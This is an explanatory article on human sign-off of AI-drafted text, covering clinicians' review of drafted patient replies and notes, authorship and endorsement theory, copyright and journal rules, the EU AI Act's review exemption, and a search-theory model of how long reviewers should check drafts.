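# Human sign-off on AI-drafted text: what reviewers accept, what they check and what their approval means

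## How a machine draft becomes a person's text

In human sign-off on AI-drafted text, a language model (software that composes text by predicting likely words) writes something that a person then releases under their own name. Doctors use it for replies to patients and visit notes, lawyers for court filings, police officers for incident reports, and office workers for email. The model's text is the *draft*. The *reviewer* is the person who reads, edits, approves or discards it, and the *sign-off* is the act that releases it, such as a signature, a click on "send" or a tap on a suggested phrase.

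Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients base much of their case for safety on the reviewer. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Dutch academic hospital in Groningen, cites the "human in the loop" principle, under which a responsible clinician always reviews the model's draft. How much this protects patients depends on what the clinician does between seeing the draft and sending the reply, and most of that leaves no record.

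### From the patient's question to the doctor's reply

A patient of UC San Diego Health wrote to a doctor through the hospital's online portal. Judging by the answer, the message was about a knee that had stopped hurting, an elbow that still hurt, and some test results. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) prints both the model's draft and the reply the doctor sent.

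*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford's system, also supplied by the medical-records company Epic, prepares a draft before the doctor sees it. One model sorts the patient's message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork), each with its own prompt, a set of standing instructions. The software adds the message, some items from the chart such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note to the prompt. A second, stronger model then writes the draft. Stanford excluded messages that were not in English, had attachments or were sent by someone else on the patient's behalf. Because of these exclusions and technical failures, a quarter of the messages that clinicians answered had no draft.

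Other people have already exercised judgement before the signer sees a draft. In Groningen, a team of medical and technical experts wrote the prompts, tested each version on at least 20 old messages per category, and then finalised them. The clinicians who sent the replies had no access to these prompts.

At San Diego the draft usually arrived within a minute of the patient's message. The doctor saw the message and the draft in separate boxes, with two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". Reading the message first lets the doctor form a view to check the draft against, instead of first seeing the patient's problem as the model presents it.

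The 103-word elbow draft included a possible x-ray or referral for physical therapy and a statement that no test results were available. The doctor kept the first sentence, about the knee, and replaced the rest with an explanation that x-rays were unlikely to show much without an acute injury and that an examination should come first. The reply was 59 words long. Tai-Seale and colleagues remark that the clinical advice the doctor removed was outside the draft's scope.

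Another patient had written about a weight-loss prescription. The draft reply, written in the first person as the doctor, offered to prescribe a higher dose and promised to add a vaccination to the chart and check the records to see whether more lab tests were needed. The doctor kept the pleasantries, replaced the offer of a prescription with a concern about the strength of the dose, and changed the promise to review the records into a statement that the doctor had reviewed them. A model could also have written that statement, but it is true only if the doctor opened the records, and the reply screen is the same whether or not the doctor did.

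Pressing "Start with Draft" set up an automatic closing with the doctor's name, and by default the message included a line stating that the doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. The elbow draft already ended with this line, with an Epic employee's name in it, before the doctor had changed a word. Because the line is a default, it doesn't show what the doctor did, and patients see the same words whether the doctor rewrote the whole reply or only skimmed it. The Groningen software prevented clinicians from sending a draft straight from the first screen. They had to open it as a reply first, which blocks the quickest way to send a draft by accident but doesn't ensure that they read it again.

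### What "approved" covers

Machine drafts vary in how hard they are to check, and doctors' replies fall somewhere in the middle. A phone keyboard that offers the next word is at the easy end, because the writer can see the whole suggestion at a glance and knows whether it is what they meant. The keyboard is the simplest *suggestion interface*, a screen that offers words, phrases or whole replies to accept while a person writes. A report of many pages is at the hard end, because the signer has to compare it with something outside it, such as a patient's chart, a recording, a body of case law or the events it describes.

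Essay writers already use models to different degrees. In the user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), some people asked a model for ideas, arguments or a review, while others had it expand their own text, finish an essay from their first paragraph, or write the whole essay. Some academic referees now submit machine-generated reviews as their own judgement. The paper cites an analysis by Emi (2025), which estimated that over 21% of the 75,000 reviews written for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were machine-generated.

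People can truthfully say they approved a text even when they considered different amounts of it or had different means of checking it. Someone who accepts three hundred suggested words one after another approves every part but may never consider the text as a whole. Signing a forty-page report approves all of it at once, though the signer may never have considered some of the parts. The doctor who examined a patient can check the visit note against memory, while a colleague who signs the same note while covering for her has only the note.

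### Author, endorser, and the person who answers for it

Authorship, endorsement and responsibility for a text usually belong to the same person, but they can be separated. *Authorship* means having originated the wording or ideas, in whatever sense a given rule or theory requires. Theories differ, so a person who approves a draft may count as its author under some but not others. *Endorsement* means standing behind what the text says, whoever worded it. *Responsibility* means having to answer for it. When a government minister reads out a speechwriter's text, the speechwriter is ordinarily the author of the words, while the minister endorses them and answers for them in parliament.

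Writing a text, endorsing it and answering for it can be separate, as they were when S. M. Krishna, then India's foreign minister, spoke at the UN Security Council in February 2011. Rediff's *Krishna reads out wrong speech at UN!* (2011) reports that he read out the speech of his Portuguese counterpart, Luis Amado, for nearly three minutes before an Indian diplomat corrected him. He apparently did not notice because the opening was so general. He had not written the text, and he can hardly have endorsed it as India's position when he did not know whose it was, but he was still held responsible for it. In Deccan Herald's *'Krishna has no moral right to continue as External Affairs Min'*, a politician named Naidu declares that Krishna has lost the right to his post and calls on the prime minister to explain how it happened.

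In 2023, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, broke off partway through a speech to parliament to tell members that what she had just read was "not from me", according to RTÉ's *Danish Prime Minister delivers speech partly written by AI*. She had chosen to read the AI-written passage to make a point about AI, and she remained responsible for that choice even though she disowned authorship of the text.

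In a speech on 9 June 2026, Bill Oliver, a member of the New Brunswick legislature in Canada, read aloud a chatbot's remark that what followed was "a more natural, flowing version of that section". Global News' *Video of New Brunswick politician’s apparent AI use goes viral* counts two more such lines in the speech. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Viral Canadian Politician Who Read AI Slop in Speech Apologises*, he later said that the prompts had stayed in when he printed the final version, and that "the sentiment of my speech was certainly mine". He was claiming to endorse the speech, without addressing who wrote it. He may well have been sincere about its position on the bill, but he could not have endorsed sentences he did not know were there. Likewise, someone who signs a draft after reading half of it cannot endorse the unread half.

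### Two ways a draft works on its reader

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The elbow draft, which said that no test results were available, shows how it could happen. A doctor writing that sentence from scratch would have to look for the results first, but may leave it in a draft on the assumption that the software has already searched for them.

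Krishna made much the same mistake as Oliver, but with a text that a person had written. People read things out without taking them in, so Oliver's speech alone is not enough to blame the machine. That would require comparing how the same reviewer handles the same error with and without the belief that a computer produced the text.

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first version on every later edit. The reply about the weight-loss drug may be an example. The doctor changed most of the medical substance, but the finished message is slightly longer than the draft and covers the holiday weekend, the billing problem, the dose, the vaccines, the lab tests and the patient's trip to Thailand in the same order. We can't tell from one message what the doctor would have written without a draft, so comparisons between groups are more useful. In a study of 122 physicians, Tai-Seale and colleagues estimated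 that replies grew by 17.9% when drafts were available. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Chen and colleagues in which six cancer doctors answered invented patient messages. Their replies became longer and more consistent with a model's help. Anchoring would produce both effects, but so would doctors deciding that the extra sentences were worth keeping.

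More checking helps against automation bias but does little about anchoring, because a doctor can verify every sentence of a draft and still not think of the question it left out.

### What the usual measures count

Researchers can seldom watch a reviewer read, so they count what the software logs.

The *use rate* is the share of offered drafts that people take up, edited or not. Garcia and colleagues counted a draft as used when the clinician clicked "start with draft", but a click is weak evidence that the clinician kept the text. In Groningen, clinicians began from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but the sent message matched the draft by 10% or more on a word-overlap score in only 227 of those, about a quarter of all replies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians had clicked the wrong button and then deleted the draft. The result also depends on the score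 used, since the 302 replies below 10% had a median match of 58% on a second overlap score, which calculates its percentage differently. The use rate also misses some of a draft's influence, because a doctor who reads the draft, takes its main idea and clicks "Start Blank Reply" is counted as not having used it.

*Unedited acceptance* is sign-off without changing a word. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Physicians left 143 of 960 such notes (14.9%) exactly as the model wrote them, but the figure doesn't distinguish notes that needed no changes from notes that nobody read. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%. Part of that range may come from how well the drafts suit each specialty rather than how carefully physicians reviewed them, since the typical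 family-practice note had 8.3% of its words changed and the typical ear, nose and throat note 34.4%. The supplier's edit figures covered only about one in eight of the notes in the pilot.

Hu and colleagues cite a trial by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used 2.6% of drafted replies with minimal or no edits. This rate is not directly comparable with the 14.9% because it is a share of all drafts, and clinicians used fewer than a fifth of them in any form.

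*Edit distance* counts the changes between the draft and the text finally released. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, used a program to compare the two versions word by word and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in 200 visit notes. They then read the changes, which show that a small edit can matter more than a large one. One clinician put "likely" in front of "due to", which turned a settled cause into a suspected one. Another small edit changed the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. Clinicians also broke long paragraphs into bullet lists and moved the patient's surgical history under its own heading, which can add many changes to the count without altering any facts. A reviewer can therefore rework most of a draft and still miss its one serious error. Guo and colleagues did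 not check whether the finished notes were correct.

*Escaped errors*, the errors still in the text after sign-off, are the closest measure of what a patient or a judge would care about. They are also the hardest to count, because somebody has to know the right answer. Experimenters avoid this problem by putting mistakes, called *planted errors*, into the draft themselves. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may catch fewer of a language model's mistakes, which tend to come in fluent sentences, whereas misheard words often look wrong on the page. The same paper describes omissions as especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

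Time logs don't settle whether anyone read the draft. They measure reading time from when the clinician last opens the message to the click that begins a reply. If a doctor clicks first and then reads the draft, the log records that reading as writing time.

### The kinds of evidence

Philosophers can argue about what approval must involve before a text counts as one's own, and formal models can be used to work out how much checking is worth a reviewer's time, but neither approach shows how reviewers behave. Controlled experiments can show this under conditions the researchers set. Researchers plant errors, change the screen and compare groups, often with participants who have less to lose than a doctor with a patient waiting. Questionnaires can measure the *sense of ownership*, the feeling that a text is one's own, but they depend on people knowing how they worked and being willing to admit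 it.

Records of deployed systems come from real work, but they rarely include a correct answer to check the text against. They are also scarcer than the number of publications suggests. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients published between 2023 and 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages, not drafts in a working inbox. Court cases give the fullest account of how a false statement got past the person who signed it and whom the judge held responsible, but they cover only the errors that somebody caught.

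## Whether approving a text makes it one's own

In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the speaker of a sentence into several roles, which different people can fill. EMCA Wiki, a reference site for researchers who study conversation, defines the three main ones. The *animator* is the person speaking, the *author* is the person who selected the words, and the *principal* is the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the words express. One person usually fills all three roles, but when Krishna read out the Portuguese minister's speech at the UN, he was only its animator.

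Listeners keep track of these roles without needing a theory. *Interactive Footing* (2007), by the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin, analyses a story in which a woman called Ann repeats something her husband Don said. Everyone hears the remark in Ann's voice, but she tells the story in a way that holds Don responsible for it, because he came up with it.

In Goffman's terms, a doctor who sends an unedited draft is its animator, at least loosely, because she sends it under her name. The model selected the words. Goffman had people in mind, but *Participation* (2004), by Charles and Marjorie Goodwin, describes his "author" as the "entity responsible for constructing the words". A language model fits that description if "responsible" means only that the words came from it.

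The disputed role is the principal, which EMCA Wiki defines by belief and the Goodwins define as the party socially responsible for what is said. Goffman's definition in "Footing" includes both, since his principal is someone whose beliefs the words express and who is committed to what they say. People speaking their own minds meet both conditions. A doctor who releases a draft she hasn't read is responsible for it, but the draft doesn't express her beliefs, so she meets only the condition of responsibility.

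Grammar doesn't settle whose words a text contains. Goffman points out that nothing in syntax requires the person who says the words to be the person in whose name they are spoken. San Diego's draft about the weight-loss prescription used "I" to mean the doctor before any doctor had seen it.

### Approval as commitment

Suppose a water main bursts, and after the repair a model drafts a public notice saying that the tap water is safe to drink. The draft adds that private wells are safe too, although nobody has tested them. Officials in three towns each receive this draft and release it unchanged. The first does so after comparing it with the laboratory results, having the wells tested, and agreeing with every sentence. The second skims it and notices the claim about tap water but misses the one about wells. The third releases it without opening it.

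On one account of assertion, all three officials have told their towns that the water and the wells are safe. The philosopher Robert Brandom defends the idea that to assert something is to take on a commitment. A person who asserts a claim lets other people rely on it and accepts responsibility for defending it if challenged. It doesn't matter who composed the sentence or what the person was thinking at the time. A president who promises aid in a speechwriter's words has promised aid. A spokesperson can commit a government to a position in sentences that no minister has read, because the ministers authorised her to speak for them.

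Residents can't see whether an official read a notice before signing it, so they have good reason to want the signature to commit the official either way. If signing an unread notice committed nobody, an official who never opened the file would have a better excuse than one who read it carefully and made a mistake. English courts have long rejected that excuse in contract cases. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner had signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held her to it because nobody had misled her about what it said.

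The sentence about wells is harder for the commitment account. If a resident calls the official who skimmed the notice and asks whether untested wells are safe, she will say no. On this account, she endorsed a claim that she rejects as soon as she hears it. A defender can answer that people are often committed to consequences of their own statements that they haven't noticed, and that they have to defend or retract them when somebody points them out. That seems right about commitment, but it shows that she endorsed the claim only if standing behind a claim just means being on record as having made it.

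The comparison with a spokesperson is also imperfect because she carries some of the responsibility herself. Ministers brief her, reporters can ask her what she meant, and she can lose her job for getting the policy wrong. A model is given a prompt, but nobody can discipline it, so the share of responsibility a spokesperson would carry falls on the person who approved the draft or on the organisation that installed the software.

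Releasing a text doesn't always commit the person to it, either. Krishna read out Portugal's speech by mistake, but this didn't commit India to Portugal's position, because the error was obvious once someone noticed whose speech it was. Readers of a fluent notice about the town's water supply have no such clue that a sentence is wrong, so they will take it as the town's statement.

### Signing without a view

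People want an official's signature on a notice to show that somebody competent considered it and thought it was true, as well as to give them someone to complain to. Suppose nine in ten AI-drafted notices are correct. If the official signs and releases all of them unread, a signed notice is also correct nine times in ten, so the signature gives residents no extra reason to believe it. If she reads them and stops half of the wrong ones but none of the correct ones, 5 wrong notices reach the public for every 90 correct ones, and a signed notice is correct about 95% of the time.

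A person can agree or disagree with a claim only if she knows what it is, which is the best reason for holding that endorsement needs understanding. The official who never opened the file is bound by the notice much as the café owner was bound by the small print, but the official has no view about wells for the notice to express. Some signers have a duty to check the text first, as lawyers do with court filings. That duty would be pointless if a signature already showed that the signer had understood the text.

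The argument doesn't require anyone to repeat the laboratory's work. The official needs to know what the notice claims and to have some grounds for thinking it true, and a colleague's test results are good grounds. Ministers can meet the same standard when they sign budgets containing thousands of figures they could not derive, as can hospital directors when they sign annual reports that forty people wrote.

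Trust is a harder case. A manager signs an assistant's letters unread because the assistant has written them for ten years and hardly ever makes a mistake. She believes that each letter is probably fine, and an official who knows how often a particular model gets notices right could believe the same of its next draft. But these are beliefs about the drafter. If asked why she thinks the wells are safe, the manager or the official could only say that the source is usually reliable, while residents who read "the wells are safe" above her signature will assume that she knows something about the wells.

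The official who skimmed the text endorsed only the claim about tap water, but her signature covers both claims. A household with a well can't tell that she endorsed only one.

When the error comes out, both officials have to answer for the notice, but they owe different apologies. The one who read about the wells and believed it should say that she was mistaken. The one who never opened the file had no belief to be mistaken about, so she has to admit instead that she didn't read it. The commitment argument looks right about responsibility and the understanding argument looks right about endorsement. Much of the disagreement comes from using "endorse" for both.

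### Blame without credit

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that someone who uses a language model can deserve full blame for a bad text without deserving full credit for a good one. People earn credit for writing through the skill and effort they put into it, and the model has supplied much of both. Blame doesn't depend on skill or effort in the same way, because a person can deserve it for releasing a text carelessly, whoever composed it.

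The same holds in cases that predate AI, though it may sound unfair to the user. A lifeguard who sleeps through a quiet afternoon deserves no praise if nobody drowns, but would deserve blame if somebody did. Likewise, the official who released the notice unread deserves no credit for telling people the water and the wells were safe, even if they turn out to be. The official who skimmed it deserves a little credit for the sentence she took in, but none if the other one happens to be right.

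The official who checked everything has earned credit for the checking, though not for the prose, just as editors and film directors get recognition for their judgement about other people's work. But she has difficulty proving that she did it, because the town never hears about a dangerous notice she stops, and a good notice she passes looks exactly like one approved without being read.

Whether the blame is fair depends on what the reviewer could have done. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, the human operators took the blame, which protected the technology's reputation.

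Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about medicine in *Clinician in the loop*, arguing that this form of oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may get care she doesn't need. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document and justify not taking a biopsy, and the patient may be harmed if the tool was right. The example involves a flagged scan, but a drafted report containing the words "highly suspicious" would leave the doctor with the same choice.

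Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which names four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. These conditions help distinguish a careless reviewer from a crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. An official with the laboratory results on her desk and a free half hour meets all four, and deserves the blame if she doesn't check the results. If her employer gives her sixty notices a day and no access to the results, most of the blame belongs to the employer. Some may still be hers because she could have refused to sign, though people in that position often have a lot to lose by refusing.

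### Copyright and the choice of words

Copyright offices and courts have to decide who authored a text even when no one disputes who is responsible for it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright in the United States protects a generative model's output only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements, and giving the model a prompt is not enough. In a text, those elements include the wording and structure but not the ideas or facts.

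The Copyright Office had explained why in its 2023 guidance, which *The Copyright Office and the First Two AI Reports* (Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe, 2025) reprints at length. In the Office's example, a user asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. She can expect a poem that mentions copyright and sounds like Shakespeare, but the model determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office compared her prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist.

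A reviewer looks at the result and decides that it will do, which this user hasn't yet done. Schwabe's *Copyright Office Releases Second AI Report* describes an argument for "authorship by adoption" that several people put to the Office. They thought that a person who picks, from many outputs, the one closest to what she had in mind has exercised enough judgement for copyright. Photography strengthens the argument. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the Office's manual, under which ten members of a photography club could each register a picture of the Washington Monument taken on the same afternoon, even when some look remarkably similar. If so little is enough for a photographer, it isn't obvious why choosing a text after weighing every word should not count.

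The Office rejected the argument. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, it said the issue was how much control the person had, not how predictable the result was. A photographer is still mainly responsible for how a picture came out even if a wild animal wanders into the frame, while someone who revises a prompt and tries again is rolling the dice again. Authors Alliance quotes the Office as writing that the final output shows the user's "acceptance of the AI system's interpretation, rather than authorship" of what it expresses. The Office had already refused to register an image for which Jason Allen said he had used more than 600 prompts.

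Selecting, arranging and editing can still earn copyright protection for what the person added. The Copyright Office registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* for its human-written text and for the selection and arrangement of its pictures and words, but not for the individual AI-generated images. The guidance, as reprinted by Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe, also cites an older case about a book whose words supposedly came from spiritual beings. A federal appeals court held that such a book could have copyright only if a human had selected and arranged the revelations.

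The line between editing and prompting is harder to defend for text than for pictures. A lawyer who cuts a draft's third paragraph by half and moves the conclusion to the top may have added something protectable. If she tells the model to make the same changes, she may end up with the same page but a weaker claim to protection. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows the law on generative AI, welcomed the Office's openness to editing but disagreed that editing can be separated from repeated prompting. The Office would presumably answer that the lawyer controlled each change in the first case and only asked for it in the second. That is true, but a reader couldn't tell which case was which by comparing the two pages.

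Stephen Thaler's lawsuit, the best-known American case on machine authorship, doesn't settle any of this, because his copyright application included no human editor or approver. Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture made by his "Creativity Machine", naming the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) quotes the federal appeals court in Washington as holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court turned down his appeal without comment on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in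 AI-Generated Works* says the remaining question is how much human authorship a work needs. Allen's suit against the Office comes closer to that question, although it too concerns a picture.

None of the three officials gets copyright in the wording of the water notice, not even the one who spent an hour checking it. Making an important correction may not give a reviewer copyright either. The clinician who corrected the Keppra dose may have made the most valuable edit in the note, but a dose is a fact, so the change adds almost no expression. Someone who rewrote the same note in livelier prose but left the wrong dose in would have a stronger copyright claim.

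### Why a journal can reach the opposite answer

Scientific journals give checking much more weight in their definition of authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to meet four conditions. The author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for its intellectual content, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Approval is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a head of department who only approves the manuscript is not an author.

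A researcher who ran a trial can qualify as an author of the paper by critically reviewing a draft that somebody else wrote, even if she wrote none of it herself. But in the United States she would have no copyright claim to wording that a model produced and she left unchanged. The rules differ because copyright rewards people for expression, while a journal needs someone who knows the work well enough to explain it when a reader finds a mistake.

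Reading the manuscript also matters for journals in a way it doesn't for copyright. A co-author who skims the manuscript has arguably not reviewed it critically, and one who never opens it certainly hasn't, unless she drafted part of it. Both have still agreed to be accountable for it. Editors mostly take co-authors' word for what they did.

The medical editors' committee and the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, decided in 2023 that chatbots can't be authors, because software can't take responsibility for the work. Both committees hold the human authors responsible for everything in the paper, including anything a model produced. The authors must also disclose how they used the model, even if they reviewed the draft thoroughly.

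### Review as an alternative to disclosure in the EU

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The requirement does not apply if the text has been through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company also "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

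The labelling rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amending law known as the AI Omnibus did not postpone it. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines of 20 July that the Omnibus extends the deadline to 2 December only for the separate duty to mark AI output in a machine-detectable way, and only for providers whose systems were on the market before August. A text that a model wrote in the spring still needs a label if somebody publishes it in the autumn without review.

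Much of the writing that people now sign off falls outside Article 50(4). The Commission counts a text as published only when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, and it excludes private professional correspondence and internal documents. A doctor's reply to a patient therefore needs no label under the article, whether or not the doctor read it. The article does cover the water notice. The Commission's examples include an AI-generated storm warning on a weather service's social media page.

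The Commission defines review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, which must include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses it in practice. A spelling check doesn't count, and neither does having an editorial policy or "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement".

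The official who compared the notice with the test results can publish it without a label, as long as her agency also takes editorial responsibility. The official who never opened the file has to label it, and the one who skimmed it almost certainly does too, since she checked no facts. It makes no difference that none of them edited anything. The Commission treats responsibility as a condition separate from review, so an agency that is plainly responsible for its notices still has to label the ones nobody examined. The ultimate legal responsibility for publication must lie with a person, company or office whose name and contact details, the Commission says, should be easy for the public to find.

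If the town's press office asks a model to rewrite the approved notice for social media, and the rewrite changes its substance, the exemption lapses until somebody reviews the new version.

The argument for this arrangement is that readers mainly need to know whether a competent person checked the text and will answer for it, which they can't learn from an "AI-generated" label. One objection is that they have to take the checking on trust, because an unlabelled notice that an expert spent an hour on looks the same as one that someone illegally released without reading. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but an inspector would first need evidence of what the reviewer did. The Commission lets organisations rely on their professional standards, or on an approved code of practice, to demonstrate compliance. It also lists AI-generated safety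 warnings "approved by a public official" among the texts that qualify, without describing what the official did before approving them. Given the definition, the official in that example must have actually examined the text, but a busy agency could easily conclude that a signature is enough. The Commission calls the guidelines a first interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice may yet read the article differently.

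### The reviewer as reassurance

Some critics doubt that serious review happens often enough for rules to depend on it. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint article in *The Lancet* of 6 June, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human oversight of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They say time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to cursory review and approval. They think it unrealistic and possibly dangerous to assume that someone will always be available to check in many poorer countries, where a clinician may have an extraordinary number of patients and few diagnostic resources. They also argue that a model can repeat an existing inequity on an enormous scale, and that oversight built around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once.

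Their article argues from existing studies and political theory rather than a new experiment, and it covers medical AI in general, not only drafted text. Measuring how often review is superficial requires experiments and workplace records. But the point about a single reviewer holds even if every clinician is conscientious. A doctor can carefully check that one letter is correct and still have no way of knowing that the model writes shorter and less helpful letters to some groups of patients than to others.

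Abulibdeh and colleagues look mostly to institutions for a remedy. They want legal liability to move from clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) presents his article as a call to reduce their role.

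Without a reviewer, knowledge of the individual patient could be lost. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides the governance of medical AI among national regulators, the hospital, and the provider in the room, who presumably knows the patient. The regulator can test a model on thousands of cases, but it can't know, as the San Diego doctor did, that a particular patient's sore elbow didn't follow a recent injury. The critics make a much stronger case against relying on the reviewer as the only safeguard than against having a reviewer at all.

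A symbolic reviewer can also leave patients worse off than no reviewer. The EU's data protection law gives people safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, including a right to information about the logic involved. Once a clinician signs, the decision may no longer be solely automated, and the patient may lose that right. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from these safeguards, but a patient can't tell from a signed letter how much the clinician did before signing it.

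## How much checking a reviewer has reason to do

A reviewer can almost always check something else. An official who has compared a water notice with the laboratory results could also call the laboratory to ask whether it tested the right samples, and a doctor could read a patient's whole chart before answering a question about an elbow. Each further check takes time and is usually less likely than the one before to reveal a mistake, so a sensible reviewer stops at some point.

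In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, works out how much checking a reviewer has reason to do. The paper builds on the theory of search that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. A reviewer reading a draft that may contain no error is in much the same position as a lookout scanning the sea for a vessel that may not be there. The longer either looks without finding anything, the less another minute is likely to achieve.

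### Checking as a search

Lijo's model uses four quantities. The error rate, q, is the share of drafts that contain an error serious enough to matter. κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, R is the time it takes to repair an error the reviewer has found, and c is the time someone must later spend on an error the reviewer did not find. The last three are measured in minutes, which works well enough for a wrong figure in a business report but is awkward for an injury to a patient.

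If a reviewer checks a faulty draft for V minutes, the chance of finding the error is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where e is about 2.718. With κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

Finding an error saves c − R minutes, because the reviewer spends R minutes repairing it and nobody has to spend c minutes on it later. At the start of the search, a minute of checking turns up an error in roughly q/κ of drafts. That minute is worth spending only if q(c − R)/κ is more than 1, which means that the error rate has to be above a threshold:

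q† = κ/(c − R)

Below the threshold, the reviewer should sign without checking. Above it, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†), where ln is the natural logarithm.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. The reviewer should stop checking when the chance that an error remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who knows that rate should check each draft for about 12 minutes. About 0.85% of drafts will still go out with an error. Further checking would catch some of these, but each extra minute would save less than a minute of later work.

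### Why better drafts may not mean fewer errors

The formula has a surprising consequence for organisations that replace their language model with a better one. With the same costs as before, it gives these results for a well-informed reviewer:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors the reviewer catches | Drafts released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
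| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer spends eight fewer minutes on each draft, but just as many errors reach the reader. With fewer errors to find, she has less reason to search, so she catches a smaller share of them. Fewer errors reach the reader only once the error rate is below the threshold at which she stops checking.

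So if a hospital buys a better AI model and sees no fall in escaped errors, it can't conclude that its staff have become careless. In this model of checking, making errors faster to find improves safety more than making the drafts somewhat more accurate. If each error took 2.5 minutes to find instead of 5, the threshold would halve. A reviewer of drafts with a 10% error rate would then spend about 8 minutes on each instead of 12 and let through half as many errors.

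The table supports abolishing review on the strength of a supplier's claimed 0.5% error rate only if that rate comes from drafts of the kind the organisation uses. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 such drafts thoroughly and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold.

### The cost of trusting too much

Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. Under the formula, she then checks for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of drafts go out with an error, ten times as many as before. Her time log looks excellent because she spends about 12 minutes less on each draft than a well-informed colleague. But the extra errors she misses take up an average of 46 minutes of other people's time per draft, so the organisation has a net loss of about 33.5 minutes per draft.

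If a reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking, the net loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. Overestimating it by the same factor wastes much less time. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are wastes about 7 minutes per draft.

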